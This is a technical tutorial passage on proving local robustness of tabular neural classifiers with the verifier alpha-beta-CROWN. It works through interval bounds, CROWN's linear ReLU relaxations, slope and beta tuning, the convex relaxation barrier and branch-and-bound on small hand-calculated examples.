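# Verifying neural network classifiers on tabular data with alpha-beta-CROWN, and why most verification work uses images

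## What a robustness certificate says about a tabular classifier

Neural network verification means proving statements about trained neural networks. Testing runs a network on a finite list of inputs, while a verifier is a program that reasons about a whole region of inputs at once. The field borrows from the older practice of proving ordinary software correct, but Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers full proofs of correctness unrealistic for neural networks, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. People can still write down partial requirements, and the one that researchers have studied most is robustness, which requires that a small change to the input leave the output unchanged.

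Most published robustness proofs are for image classifiers, but many classifiers in daily use read tabular data, in which each column (a feature) has its own meaning, unit and range. A row may be a loan application, a patient record or a summary of one network connection, and the classifier assigns it to a class such as "approve" or "refuse". A certificate is a proof that the classifier meets a stated requirement for every input in a region. Alpha-beta-CROWN is the leading program for producing such proofs.

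### A small network and its preprocessing

A hypothetical lender's table has three columns: income, existing debt and housing (own, rent or mortgage). A neural network needs numeric inputs, so the lender first turns each row into a vector of numbers. It standardises the numeric columns, as is usual, by subtracting each column's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean income is 40,000 and the standard deviation is 15,000, an income of 52,000 becomes 0.8. The lender uses one-hot encoding for housing, writing each category as a vector with a single 1 and otherwise 0s, so "rent" becomes (0, 1, 0). The three columns become five inputs.

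A fully connected network passes these inputs through a few layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In the hidden layers it then applies an activation function. The commonest is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, define such networks for any number of layers. With two hidden layers the definition comes to

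f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the input vector, the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are vectors of biases. The output f(x) holds one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest score. Many networks end with a softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a verifier can ignore it and work on the scores.

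Standardisation is a subtraction and a division, so an engineer can absorb it into the first layer's weights W₁ and bias b₁. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* does a similar rescaling for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that issue steering advisories to keep aircraft apart. The code multiplies the weights by the range of each input and adds the weighted means to the bias, so that the network accepts normalised inputs. The proof usually doesn't cover more elaborate preprocessing. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes a Python program that turned time series into histograms, which a network then classified. The researchers knew of no tool that could formally analyse the program, so they verified the network on regions of histograms.

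### The box and the margin

Local robustness is a property of the network around one record, x₀. The user picks a radius ε and lets every input number move by at most ε in either direction. The vectors that this allows form a box:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every input j}

The network is locally robust at x₀ if its predicted class is the same everywhere in the box. The sides of the box can differ in length, because a specification, the precise statement of the input region and what the output must satisfy there, can give each input its own lower and upper limits. A lender who wants to hold housing fixed sets the lower and upper limits equal to each other for each of the three housing inputs. Choosing a sensible ε for incomes, debts and ages is harder, and it depends on the unit of each column.

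To turn "the class does not change" into arithmetic, let c be the predicted class at x₀ and k any rival class. The margin is the difference between their scores:

mₖ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x)ₖ

The prediction holds as long as every margin is positive. Verification therefore means checking, for each rival class, whether the minimum margin over the box is positive. With two classes, there is only one margin to check.

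A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. In this example, which leaves out housing, the score for approval is ReLU(income − debt) and the score for refusal is ReLU(debt + 0.5), with both features standardised. An applicant with income 0.8 and debt −0.4 scores 1.2 for approval and 0.1 for refusal, a margin of 1.1. Lower income and higher debt can only reduce this margin, so the worst point of any box is the corner where income is lowest and debt highest. For ε = 0.2 that corner is (0.6, −0.2), and the margin there is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This minimum is positive, so the applicant has a certificate. For ε = 0.5 the corner is (0.3, 0.1), and the margin there is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the corner is a counterexample, an input in the region for which the specification fails. The margin at the worst corner reaches zero at a radius of about 0.37.

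In a larger network, a rise in income may increase the margin in one part of the box and decrease it in another, so the worst point may lie in the interior. Testing the corners, or a million random points, therefore does not rule out a lower margin somewhere between them.

### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a sound method proves only true statements and a complete method can prove all true statements. For networks, this means that a sound verifier never declares a false specification proved, and a complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true specification, typically because it replaces the exact minimum margin with a lower bound that is too far below the exact value.

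Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Users therefore set a timeout. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave each alpha-beta-CROWN query 45 seconds for the most computationally intensive stage of the search and recorded unfinished queries as unknown, which is not evidence for or against robustness. Unknowns made up between 1% and 5% of the queries in the main results, depending on the dataset.

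A wrong proof does much more damage than a missing one, and the field's main contest scores verifiers accordingly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that verifiers earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, get nothing for a timeout and lose 150 points for an incorrect result.

### Failed attacks, certificates and certified accuracy

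Papers on robustness often report similar-looking percentages that rest on very different evidence. Many come from attacks, which search for a counterexample. An attack usually starts from many points in the box and moves each of them step by step in the direction that lowers the margin. Finding a counterexample proves the specification false, but one may still exist if the attack fails to find it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which studies classifiers that detect intrusions from tabular summaries of network traffic, reports a worst-case detection rate of 90.9% for one neural network at radii up to 0.2. This is the lowest rate under the three attack methods that the researchers ran, so a better attack could lower it.

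An attack can miss a counterexample that exists, so a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition built to test verifiers, contains specifications with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. A verifier that reports a proof of one of these specifications is unsound. SobolBox, a tool entered that year, estimates the range of a network's outputs from well-spread samples and a local search. Its developer describes the resulting positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

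A certificate rules out every attack within the box, including those that nobody has invented yet. But it covers only one record, one box and one fixed set of weights. The lender's certificate for the applicant above does not apply to the next applicant, and it is no longer valid once the lender retrains the network.

To describe a whole classifier, researchers verify many test records and report certified accuracy, the share of records that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius was 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-step scale of pixel brightness, and alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The network classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.04%.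 Another 6.58% of the runs timed out, so the true share of images with a correct and robust answer lies between 66.04% and 72.62%.

A wider version of the same network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The wider network isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images and its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a low value can result from either.

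### Constant is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but not that the answer is right. If the lender's network wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, a certificate for that record guarantees that it also refuses everyone else in the box. A classifier that always gives the same answer is robust at every radius. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as a baseline. The baseline always predicts the majority class, and its mean accuracy over nine datasets was 43.1%.

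Li and colleagues measure the margin of the true class, whereas the definition above uses the predicted class. The two definitions agree when a record is correctly classified. A misclassified record can't be certified under Li and colleagues' definition, because its margin is already negative at x₀, but it can still be certified under the definition above, even though the prediction is wrong. Only the predicted-class definition can be applied to a new record in deployment, because the true class is not yet known. Certified accuracy also depends on the true class, so measuring it requires a test set with known labels.

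### Tabular datasets and data streams

Verification research on tabular data has relied on a few public datasets. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) takes four of them from earlier work on neural networks: Adult (census records, with income as the class), German Credit (loan applicants classed as good or bad risks), Law School (students' records) and COMPAS (defendants and whether they reoffended). The earlier work used them to check fairness and robustness as global properties, which a network must satisfy over the whole input space or a large fixed part of it.

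These are fixed tables, and a researcher can shuffle their rows without loss. In a data stream, records arrive one at a time, and the model has to predict on each as it arrives. Verma and colleagues give fraud detection, intrusion detection, sensor monitoring and clinical decision support as typical uses. The standard evaluation is test-then-train, in which each record is used to test the current model before it becomes available for learning. Two of the streams they use are electricity, with 45,312 rows, and the NOAA weather data, with 18,159. Both have eight features and two classes. These inputs are tiny for verification, since one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. The difficulty is that most stream learners update their parameters when the source of the records changes over time (concept drift), while a certificate holds only for the parameters at the time of the proof.

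### The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN

Huan Zhang's team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the open-source tool alpha-beta-CROWN, also written α,β-CROWN. Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* dates the start of the work to 2020, when the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) also began. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that the tool won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. In 2026 it again came first in both tracks, scoring 2,344.0 points to the runner-up's 2,278.6 in the regular track and 600.0 to 574.0 in the extended track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample against it.

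In the competition, the tool takes a network file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and a specification file in the VNN-LIB language. The specification describes a counterexample. For the applicant above, at ε = 0.2, it would require an income between 0.6 and 1.0, a debt between −0.6 and −0.2, and a refusal score at least as high as the approval score. If no input meets all these conditions, the certificate holds. Outside the competition, users can also write the network and its constraints directly in Python. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the general task as proving F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where for a classifier F is the margin. The program typically tries an attack, then computes guaranteed bounds on F, and splits the problem into smaller ones if the bounds are too loose. It returns "verified",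 "falsified" or "unknown".

### Two positions on image benchmarks

It is debatable whether this record on mostly visual problems is a guide to tabular classifiers. One position is that image benchmarks are a good proxy because the method is general. The verifier receives matrices and a range for each input, and it does the same calculation whether an input is a pixel's brightness or a standardised income. Li and colleagues call their tool "a general-purpose bounding engine for nonlinear functions", and they apply it to the stability of control systems with few changes. On this view, it makes sense to develop and compare verifiers on shared image data such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network with eight inputs should be an easy case. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes MNIST as a frequent starting point for evaluating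 verifiers.

The opposing position is that the specification is the hard part for tabular data. A radius of 2/255 means the same thing for every pixel, but the columns of a table have no common unit, and many of them depend on one another. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* gives eight identities that hold in every unmodified test record of its traffic data, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. An attack that moves each feature freely can break these identities and produce records that no sequence of packets could generate. A box has the same defect. It can contain impossible records, so a counterexample found inside it may be one that could never occur. It can also leave out realistic changes in which several features move a long way together. On this view, a better verifier only speeds up checks of the wrong property until someone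 who knows the data has specified which changes the classifier should withstand.

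## How linear bound propagation certifies a small network

A verifier can certify a record by finding a positive lower bound on the minimum margin over the box, without computing the exact minimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that a negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum could still be positive or negative. Alpha-beta-CROWN gets its lower bounds from bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs layer by layer. For a network with two hidden neurons, this calculation can be done by hand.

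### A network with two features

Suppose that a classifier reads two standardised features, x₁ and x₂, and that the record to certify is x₀ = (0, 0), an applicant who is average on both. The radius is 1, so each feature can move by one standard deviation in either direction. If x₁ were the lender's income column, the box would cover incomes from 25,000 to 55,000. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons, whose inputs are

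z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂

and the margin is

m(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + c

where the constant c comes from the biases of the output layer. At the record itself both neurons output 0, so the margin there is c.

In this case a short argument gives the exact minimum. The difference z₂ − z₁ equals −2x₂, which is at most 2 in the box. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so ReLU(z₂) exceeds ReLU(z₁) by at most 2, and the margin is at least c − 2. It reaches this value at the corner (1, −1), where z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 3. The minimum is therefore 0.7 for c = 2.7 and 0.3 for c = 2.3, so the record is robust in both cases. This argument depends on the special form of this network, but a verifier needs a procedure that works for any weights.

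### Interval bounds

The simplest such procedure is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. Each feature lies between −1 and 1, so 2x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and both z₁ and z₂ lie between −3 and 3. After the ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. Within these ranges, the margin is lowest when the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, which gives a lower bound of c − 3. For c = 2.7 the bound is −0.3, so this method gives no certificate.

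Each neuron's range is exact here, but combining the ranges makes the bound looser. The second neuron outputs 3 only at the corner (1, −1), where the first neuron outputs 1. Interval propagation stores one range per neuron and nothing about how the neurons vary together, so its bound includes the case where the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, which no input can produce. In a deeper network this happens at every layer, and the ranges widen from layer to layer.

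Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but they show that suitable training makes a network adapt until the bounds are tight. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, verified classifiers that label sentences as positive or negative, allowing one word to change to a synonym. For an ordinarily trained Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, intervals certified 0.6% of the test sentences as correct and robust, while linear bounds of the kind described below certified 65.0%. When they trained the Transformer with interval bounds, the interval figure rose to 76.9%. Intervals are therefore a reasonable choice for a network trained with them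 in mind. A lender with an existing model generally needs tighter bounds, and even linear bounds may not be enough. On an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older type of language network, linear bounds certified none of the test sentences.

### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the method from which alpha-beta-CROWN takes its name. CROWN tracks linear functions instead of ranges. This lets it account for two neurons depending on the same feature, so opposite effects of that feature can cancel.

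The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. Let l and u be lower and upper limits on a neuron's input over the box. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns its input unchanged everywhere in the box, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0 everywhere. In both cases it acts as a linear function and needs no approximation. The difficulty lies with unstable neurons, those with l below 0 and u above it. CROWN encloses the ReLU of an unstable neuron between two lines:

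αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l))·z − ul/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the ReLU bends upwards, its graph stays on or below this line between l and u. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

CROWN then starts from the margin and substitutes backwards towards the input. To keep the result a lower bound, it replaces a neuron by its lower line if the neuron raises the margin and by its upper line if the neuron reduces it. In the example l = −3 and u = 3 for both neurons, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1.5. The first neuron raises the margin and the second reduces it, which gives

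m(x) ≥ αz₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) + c

Writing z₁ and z₂ in terms of the features turns this into

m(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂ + c − 1.5

The right-hand side is a linear function of the two features, and it lies at or below the margin at every point of the box. Its own minimum is easy to find, because each feature can move to its worst limit independently of the others. For a function with coefficients aⱼ and constant b, and a box with centre x₀ and radius εⱼ for feature j,

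minimum over the box = (a·x₀ + b) − Σⱼ |aⱼ| εⱼ

This is the value at the centre minus the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times its radius. A column that the lender holds fixed has radius 0 and drops out of the sum. In the example the formula gives

c − 1.5 − |2α − 1| − |α + 0.5|

For c = 2.7, a slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.3, no better than the interval bound. A slope of 1 gives −1.3, which is much worse. A slope of 0.5 gives +0.2, which certifies the record because it is positive. At this slope the coefficient of x₁ is zero, because a rise in x₁ increases the inputs of both neurons equally and the two effects on the linear bound cancel.

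| Method | Bound for c = 2.7 | Bound for c = 2.3 | Radius certified for c = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.3 | −0.7 | up to 0.90 |
| CROWN, α = 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 | up to 0.90 |
| CROWN, α = 1 | −1.3 | −1.7 | up to 0.68 |
| CROWN, α = 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | up to 1.08 |
| Exact minimum | +0.7 | +0.3 | up to 1.35 |

The last column gives the radius at which each bound reaches zero. With a loose bound, the verifier can still issue a certificate, but only for a smaller radius. In this network every bound falls in proportion to the radius, so one division gives each value. In general the lines change with the radius, so Zhang and colleagues find the largest certified radius by binary search, repeating the calculation with larger or smaller boxes.

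In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, u and |l| are both 3, so every slope leaves the same area, and the rule selects 1, the worst choice. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, which is 0.5 in this example, the best value.

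The adaptive rule did better on larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the average certified radius over 100 images by 26%, from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169. But the rule sets each neuron's slope using only the shape of that neuron's ReLU, and the best slope also depends on the other neurons and on the weights between them and the output.

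### Networks with several hidden layers

The two lines for a neuron require limits l and u on its input. In the first hidden layer the closing formula supplies them exactly, since each neuron's input is a linear function of the features. Further in, CROWN treats each neuron's input as if it were the output of a smaller network and bounds it by the same backward substitution. For a network with two hidden layers, the procedure is:

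1. Apply the closing formula to every neuron in the first hidden layer to get its l and u, and draw the two lines for each unstable neuron.
2. For every neuron in the second hidden layer, substitute backwards through the first layer to get its l and u, and draw its lines.
3. Start from the margin and substitute backwards through both layers to the features.
4. Apply the closing formula to the resulting linear function.

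Each backward step through a layer of ReLUs replaces a, the coefficient of a neuron's output in the current lower bound, with a coefficient for the neuron's input. If a is positive, the new coefficient is aα. If a is negative, the new coefficient is a·u/(u − l), and the bound's constant changes by −a·ul/(u − l), which is always a reduction. In the example, the second neuron has a = −1, and the reduction is the 1.5 in the formula above. The next step multiplies the new coefficients by the layer's weights, and contributions that reach the output by different routes add up or cancel.

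Bounding the margin directly helps because bounding the two class scores separately and then subtracting would lose the cancellations between them, as interval bounds do. The starting coefficients are the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). This distance is 1.5 for a neuron with limits l = −3 and u = 3, and 0.5 for one with limits −1 and 1. Loose limits in an early layer therefore loosen the lines of later neurons, and the errors build up with depth.

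### Tuning the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed rule for α with a search, and later work calls the resulting method alpha-CROWN. The lower bound is a function of the slopes, so a program can raise it by gradient ascent, using the same software that trains neural networks. The program computes the bound's derivative with respect to each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

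The example needs a search over only one slope. For c = 2.7, the bound is α − 0.3 up to α = 0.5 and 1.7 − 3α for larger α. Suppose the search starts from CROWN's choice of α = 1, where the bound is −1.3 and its derivative is −3. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the slope to 0.7 and raises the bound to −0.4. The second moves the slope to 0.4 and raises the bound to +0.1. This positive bound is a certificate, so the verifier can stop. One more step would reach the maximum of 0.2 at α = 0.5.

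Every combination of slopes the search tries gives a valid lower bound, so the search affects only how high the bound is. A positive result is therefore a proof, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic, even if the verifier stops the search early, starts from poor slopes or never reaches the best ones.

Before this work, most complete verifiers solved the relaxed problem with a linear programming solver, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The solver can use both extreme lower lines, z and 0, for each neuron at once, and with the upper line they form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. If both methods use the same limits l and u, the solver's bound is at least as tight as CROWN's with any slopes, and the two are equal when CROWN uses the best slopes. Xu and colleagues report that gradient steps on a graphics processor (GPU) can be one or two orders of magnitude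 faster than solving the linear program.

Tuning the slopes can produce a better bound than a linear programming solver. Slopes in the early layers also affect the limits l and u of later neurons, so gradient ascent can tighten these limits while it raises the final bound. The solver must keep the limits fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, the tuned bound quickly exceeded the solution of a linear program that used the initial limits. The two-feature network cannot gain in this way because it has only one hidden layer, whose limits are already exact.

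### Time and memory

One backward substitution takes about as long as one gradient computation in training, according to Li and colleagues. Most of the running time goes to the inner layers, where every neuron needs its own bounds. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a running time proportional to m²n³. Doubling the number of layers therefore makes the calculation take about four times as long, and doubling the neurons per layer makes it take about eight times as long.

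With two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an output layer, m²n³ is about nine million, which is little work for any computer. Zhang and colleagues certified networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. They contrast this with Reluplex, an early exact verifier, which could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. The comparison is not quite fair, because Reluplex computes the exact radius and CROWN computes only a lower bound on it. Tuning the slopes adds to CROWN's time, because every gradient step requires new bounds.

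CROWN can run out of memory before it runs out of time. While it computes the limits for one layer, it stores a table of coefficients with a row for each neuron in that layer and a column for each neuron in the layer it has reached while working backward. This table holds 10,000 numbers if each layer has 100 neurons, and 100 million if each has 10,000. At the usual four bytes per number, the larger table takes about 400 megabytes. Gradient ascent also has to store intermediate results.

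The number of classes also affects memory use, because each rival class has its own margin to bound. In experiments by Xu, Shi and colleagues, a convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 used 4.42 gigabytes of GPU memory in ordinary training and 7.06 with interval bounds. With linear bounds on every margin, it used 20.52 gigabytes, and two larger networks ran out of memory. They reduced the 20.52 gigabytes to 10.34 by bounding the training loss, a single number, instead of the separate margins. A classifier that only approves or refuses loans has just one margin, so it doesn't need this extra memory.

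Hybrid methods take less computation. A verifier can compute the limits of the inner layers with intervals and use backward substitution only for the final margin, but this makes the lines looser. It can also carry linear functions forwards from the input, storing one coefficient per feature for each neuron, which takes little memory when a table has only a few columns. On the ordinarily trained Transformer, forward propagation alone certified 60.6% of the sentences with one changed word, and Xu, Shi and colleagues raised this to 65.0% by adding a backward pass.

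### Other activations and the auto_LiRPA library

The method works for ReLU and any other activation function that fits between two lines over a known range. Zhang and colleagues work out the lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, which are all S-shaped. To the right of zero these curves bend downwards, so the line joining the end points lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. To the left of zero, the joining line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the range includes zero, CROWN generally uses tangents that pass through one end point, and finds where they touch the curve by binary search.

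Take a sigmoid neuron whose input lies between 0 and 2. The line through the curve's end points is about 0.5 + 0.190z, and the tangent at z = 1 is about 0.534 + 0.197z. The two lines are at most about 0.05 apart over this range. A sigmoid is never exactly linear over a range, so every sigmoid neuron adds some error, whereas a stable ReLU neuron adds none. The extra computation is modest, about 20% more than for ReLU networks in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

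At first, researchers extended such bounds to new architectures one at a time, deriving and programming each case separately. The auto_LiRPA library, which Xu, Shi and colleagues released with their paper, automates this work for models written in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, a collective name for CROWN and related methods.

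The library breaks a model into a graph of elementary operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. Each type of operation has a rule that gives linear lower and upper bounds on its output. The library then works backwards through the graph and adds up the coefficients wherever several paths meet, much as backpropagation does with gradients. Xu, Shi and colleagues prove that the result is a valid bound on any graph without loops, provided the rule for each operation is valid.

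Alpha-beta-CROWN uses this library to compute its bounds. The operations Li and colleagues list include division, logarithms, exponentials and softmax, as well as the common activations. The rule for a product xy uses the limits of x and y to construct two linear functions below the product and two above it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies alpha-beta-CROWN to networks with sine and GeLU activations, and to LSTMs and Transformers for images, which contain such products.

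For tabular data, this range of operations lets an engineer include preprocessing in the graph. If a lender's model takes the logarithm of income or the ratio of debt to income, adding that step to the graph makes the box apply to the original columns. Each such step adds its own relaxation error, and a ratio needs a denominator that stays away from zero throughout the box.

The input region does not have to be a box either, because its shape matters only when the procedure bounds a linear function over the region. Xu, Shi and colleagues certify sentences in which up to six words may be replaced with listed synonyms. They find the linear function's minimum over all permitted replacements by dynamic programming, working one word at a time. The library can also treat a network's weights as inputs that vary within a given radius, which Xu, Shi and colleagues use to bound how much the training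 loss can rise when the weights change slightly.

### What the linear bounds leave open

For c = 2.3, the best slope in the example gives a lower bound of −0.2, although the true minimum is +0.3. Tuning the slope therefore cannot produce a certificate, and the result of this method is inconclusive.

The missing 0.5 comes from a single point, (0.5, −1), where the neuron inputs are z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. The neurons output 0 and 2 there, so the network's true margin is 0.3. The second neuron's upper line, 0.5z + 1.5, allows an output of 2.5 at that point, which would reduce the margin to −0.2. No lower line is valid, because the line must be on or above the ReLU at both ends of the range, where the ReLU's values are 0 and 3. The line 0.5z + 1.5 is the tightest upper limit that a convex relaxation can use as long as the calculation considers this neuron alone and describes it only by its total input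 z₂.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that this limit is general. Their framework covers intervals, CROWN and a range of methods based on the dual problem. None of these can do better than a linear program that uses the triangle for every ReLU and the best l and u obtainable in the same way. This also applies to alpha-CROWN, which can produce a higher bound than a linear program with looser l and u, but not than one with the best l and u.

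Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to test whether the barrier matters in practice. They solved the best linear program for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including a small fully connected one with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. For this network, with ordinary training on MNIST and a radius of 0.02, an exact solver given an hour per problem established that between 10.16% and 13.48% of the test images were misclassified or had a counterexample in the box. The best linear program failed to certify 26.41%, and a fast method of the same type as CROWN failed on 35.11%. At least 12.9% of the images were therefore robust, but no method in the framework could certify them. At a radius of 0.03, the share was at least 17%.

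These figures show that the gap can be large in a network of modest size, but they come from images with 784 inputs, so they don't measure the gap for a table with eight columns.

Training can make a network considerably easier to certify. Salman and colleagues also tested a network of the same shape that had been trained to keep its linear bounds tight. At a radius of 0.1, five times the earlier radius, its true error over the boxes was 14.45%, and the best linear program failed to certify 17.24%. But this network was somewhat less accurate, misclassifying 4.09% of unmodified images compared with 2.05% for the ordinary one.

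A verifier can get past the barrier by using information that the triangles leave out. In the example, it would be enough to know that the second neuron's output never exceeds the first's by more than 2, which is a constraint on the two neurons jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but bounds the neuron's output in terms of its individual inputs instead of their weighted sum.

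For the second neuron, one such limit is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.5. It holds at the four corners of the box, and because the ReLU bends upwards, it also holds everywhere inside. Together with a slope of 0.75 for the first neuron, it gives a lower bound of 0.75x₂ + 0.8 for c = 2.3. Its minimum over the box is 0.05, which is just enough for a certificate. In the experiments of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a fast algorithm based on such limits verified more inputs than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

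Xu, Zhang and colleagues note that tighter relaxations generally need more computation and memory. Alpha-beta-CROWN mostly keeps the less demanding two-line relaxation and tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into cases, such as z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, where the ReLU is exactly linear.

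## How branch-and-bound finishes the proofs that bounds leave open

Branch-and-bound splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each case separately. The cases together cover the box, so if each has a positive lower bound, the whole box is certified. If a case stays undecided, the verifier splits it again. In the two-feature network with c = 2.3, the best linear bound was −0.2, although the true minimum is +0.3. One split closes this gap, but only if the verifier splits in the right place.

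### Splitting a neuron

The natural place to split an unstable ReLU neuron is at zero, where its graph bends. Take z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂. In the case z₂ ≥ 0, ReLU(z₂) is simply z₂, and only the other neuron still needs a line:

m(x) ≥ αz₁ − z₂ + 2.3

Since z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, a slope of α = 1 turns the right-hand side into 2x₂ + 2.3, which is at least 0.3 in the box. When z₂ < 0, ReLU(z₂) is 0 and the margin is ReLU(z₁) + 2.3, so a slope of 0 gives a bound of 2.3. Both bounds are positive, which certifies the record. The two cases can use different slopes because α is tuned separately for each.

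Splitting z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ goes less well. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, ReLU(z₁) is exact but ReLU(z₂) still needs its upper line:

m(x) ≥ z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) + 2.3 = x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.8

The minimum of this function over the box is −1.7, at the corner (−1, −1), which is much worse than the −0.2 before the split. But z₁ is −3 at that corner, so the corner isn't part of the case z₁ ≥ 0. The formula for the minimum of a linear function covers the whole box, including points that violate this condition.

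### The multiplier beta

Older verifiers handed such conditions to a linear programming solver, which is slow. Wang and colleagues' beta-CROWN puts the condition into the linear bound itself. For the case z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the bound, where β ≥ 0. Within this case βz is never negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Outside it, z is negative, so subtracting βz raises the function there and moves the minimum over the box away from points the case excludes. For the case z < 0, the method adds βz for the same reason.

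For z₁ ≥ 0 in the example, the bound becomes

m(x) ≥ (1 − 2β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂ + 0.8

and its minimum over the box is 0.8 − |1 − 2β| − |1.5 − β|. This rises from −1.7 at β = 0 to −0.2 at β = 0.5 and then falls again.

| Case | β | Linear lower bound | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | 2x₂ + 2.3 | 0.3 |
| z₂ < 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 0 | x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.8 | −1.7 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | x₂ + 0.8 | −0.2 |
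| z₁ < 0 | 0 | −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.8 | −0.7 |
| z₁ < 0 | 0.5 | x₂ + 0.8 | −0.2 |

At β = 0.5, both cases of z₁ have the bound x₂ + 0.8, the same function that a slope of 0.5 gave before any split. Beta has recovered the tightness lost by ignoring the condition, but splitting z₁ has not improved the bound.

In a deeper network, the verifier adds or subtracts β as it substitutes backwards through the layer that contains the split neuron. It then carries the changed coefficient towards the input like any other, so for fixed β the calculation takes about as much computation as plain CROWN. Gradient ascent tunes the betas together with the slopes, and stopping early cannot lead to a false proof. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for fixed limits l and u, the best slopes and betas give exactly the value that a linear programming solver would find with the same splits.

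### Why the search ends, and how long it can take

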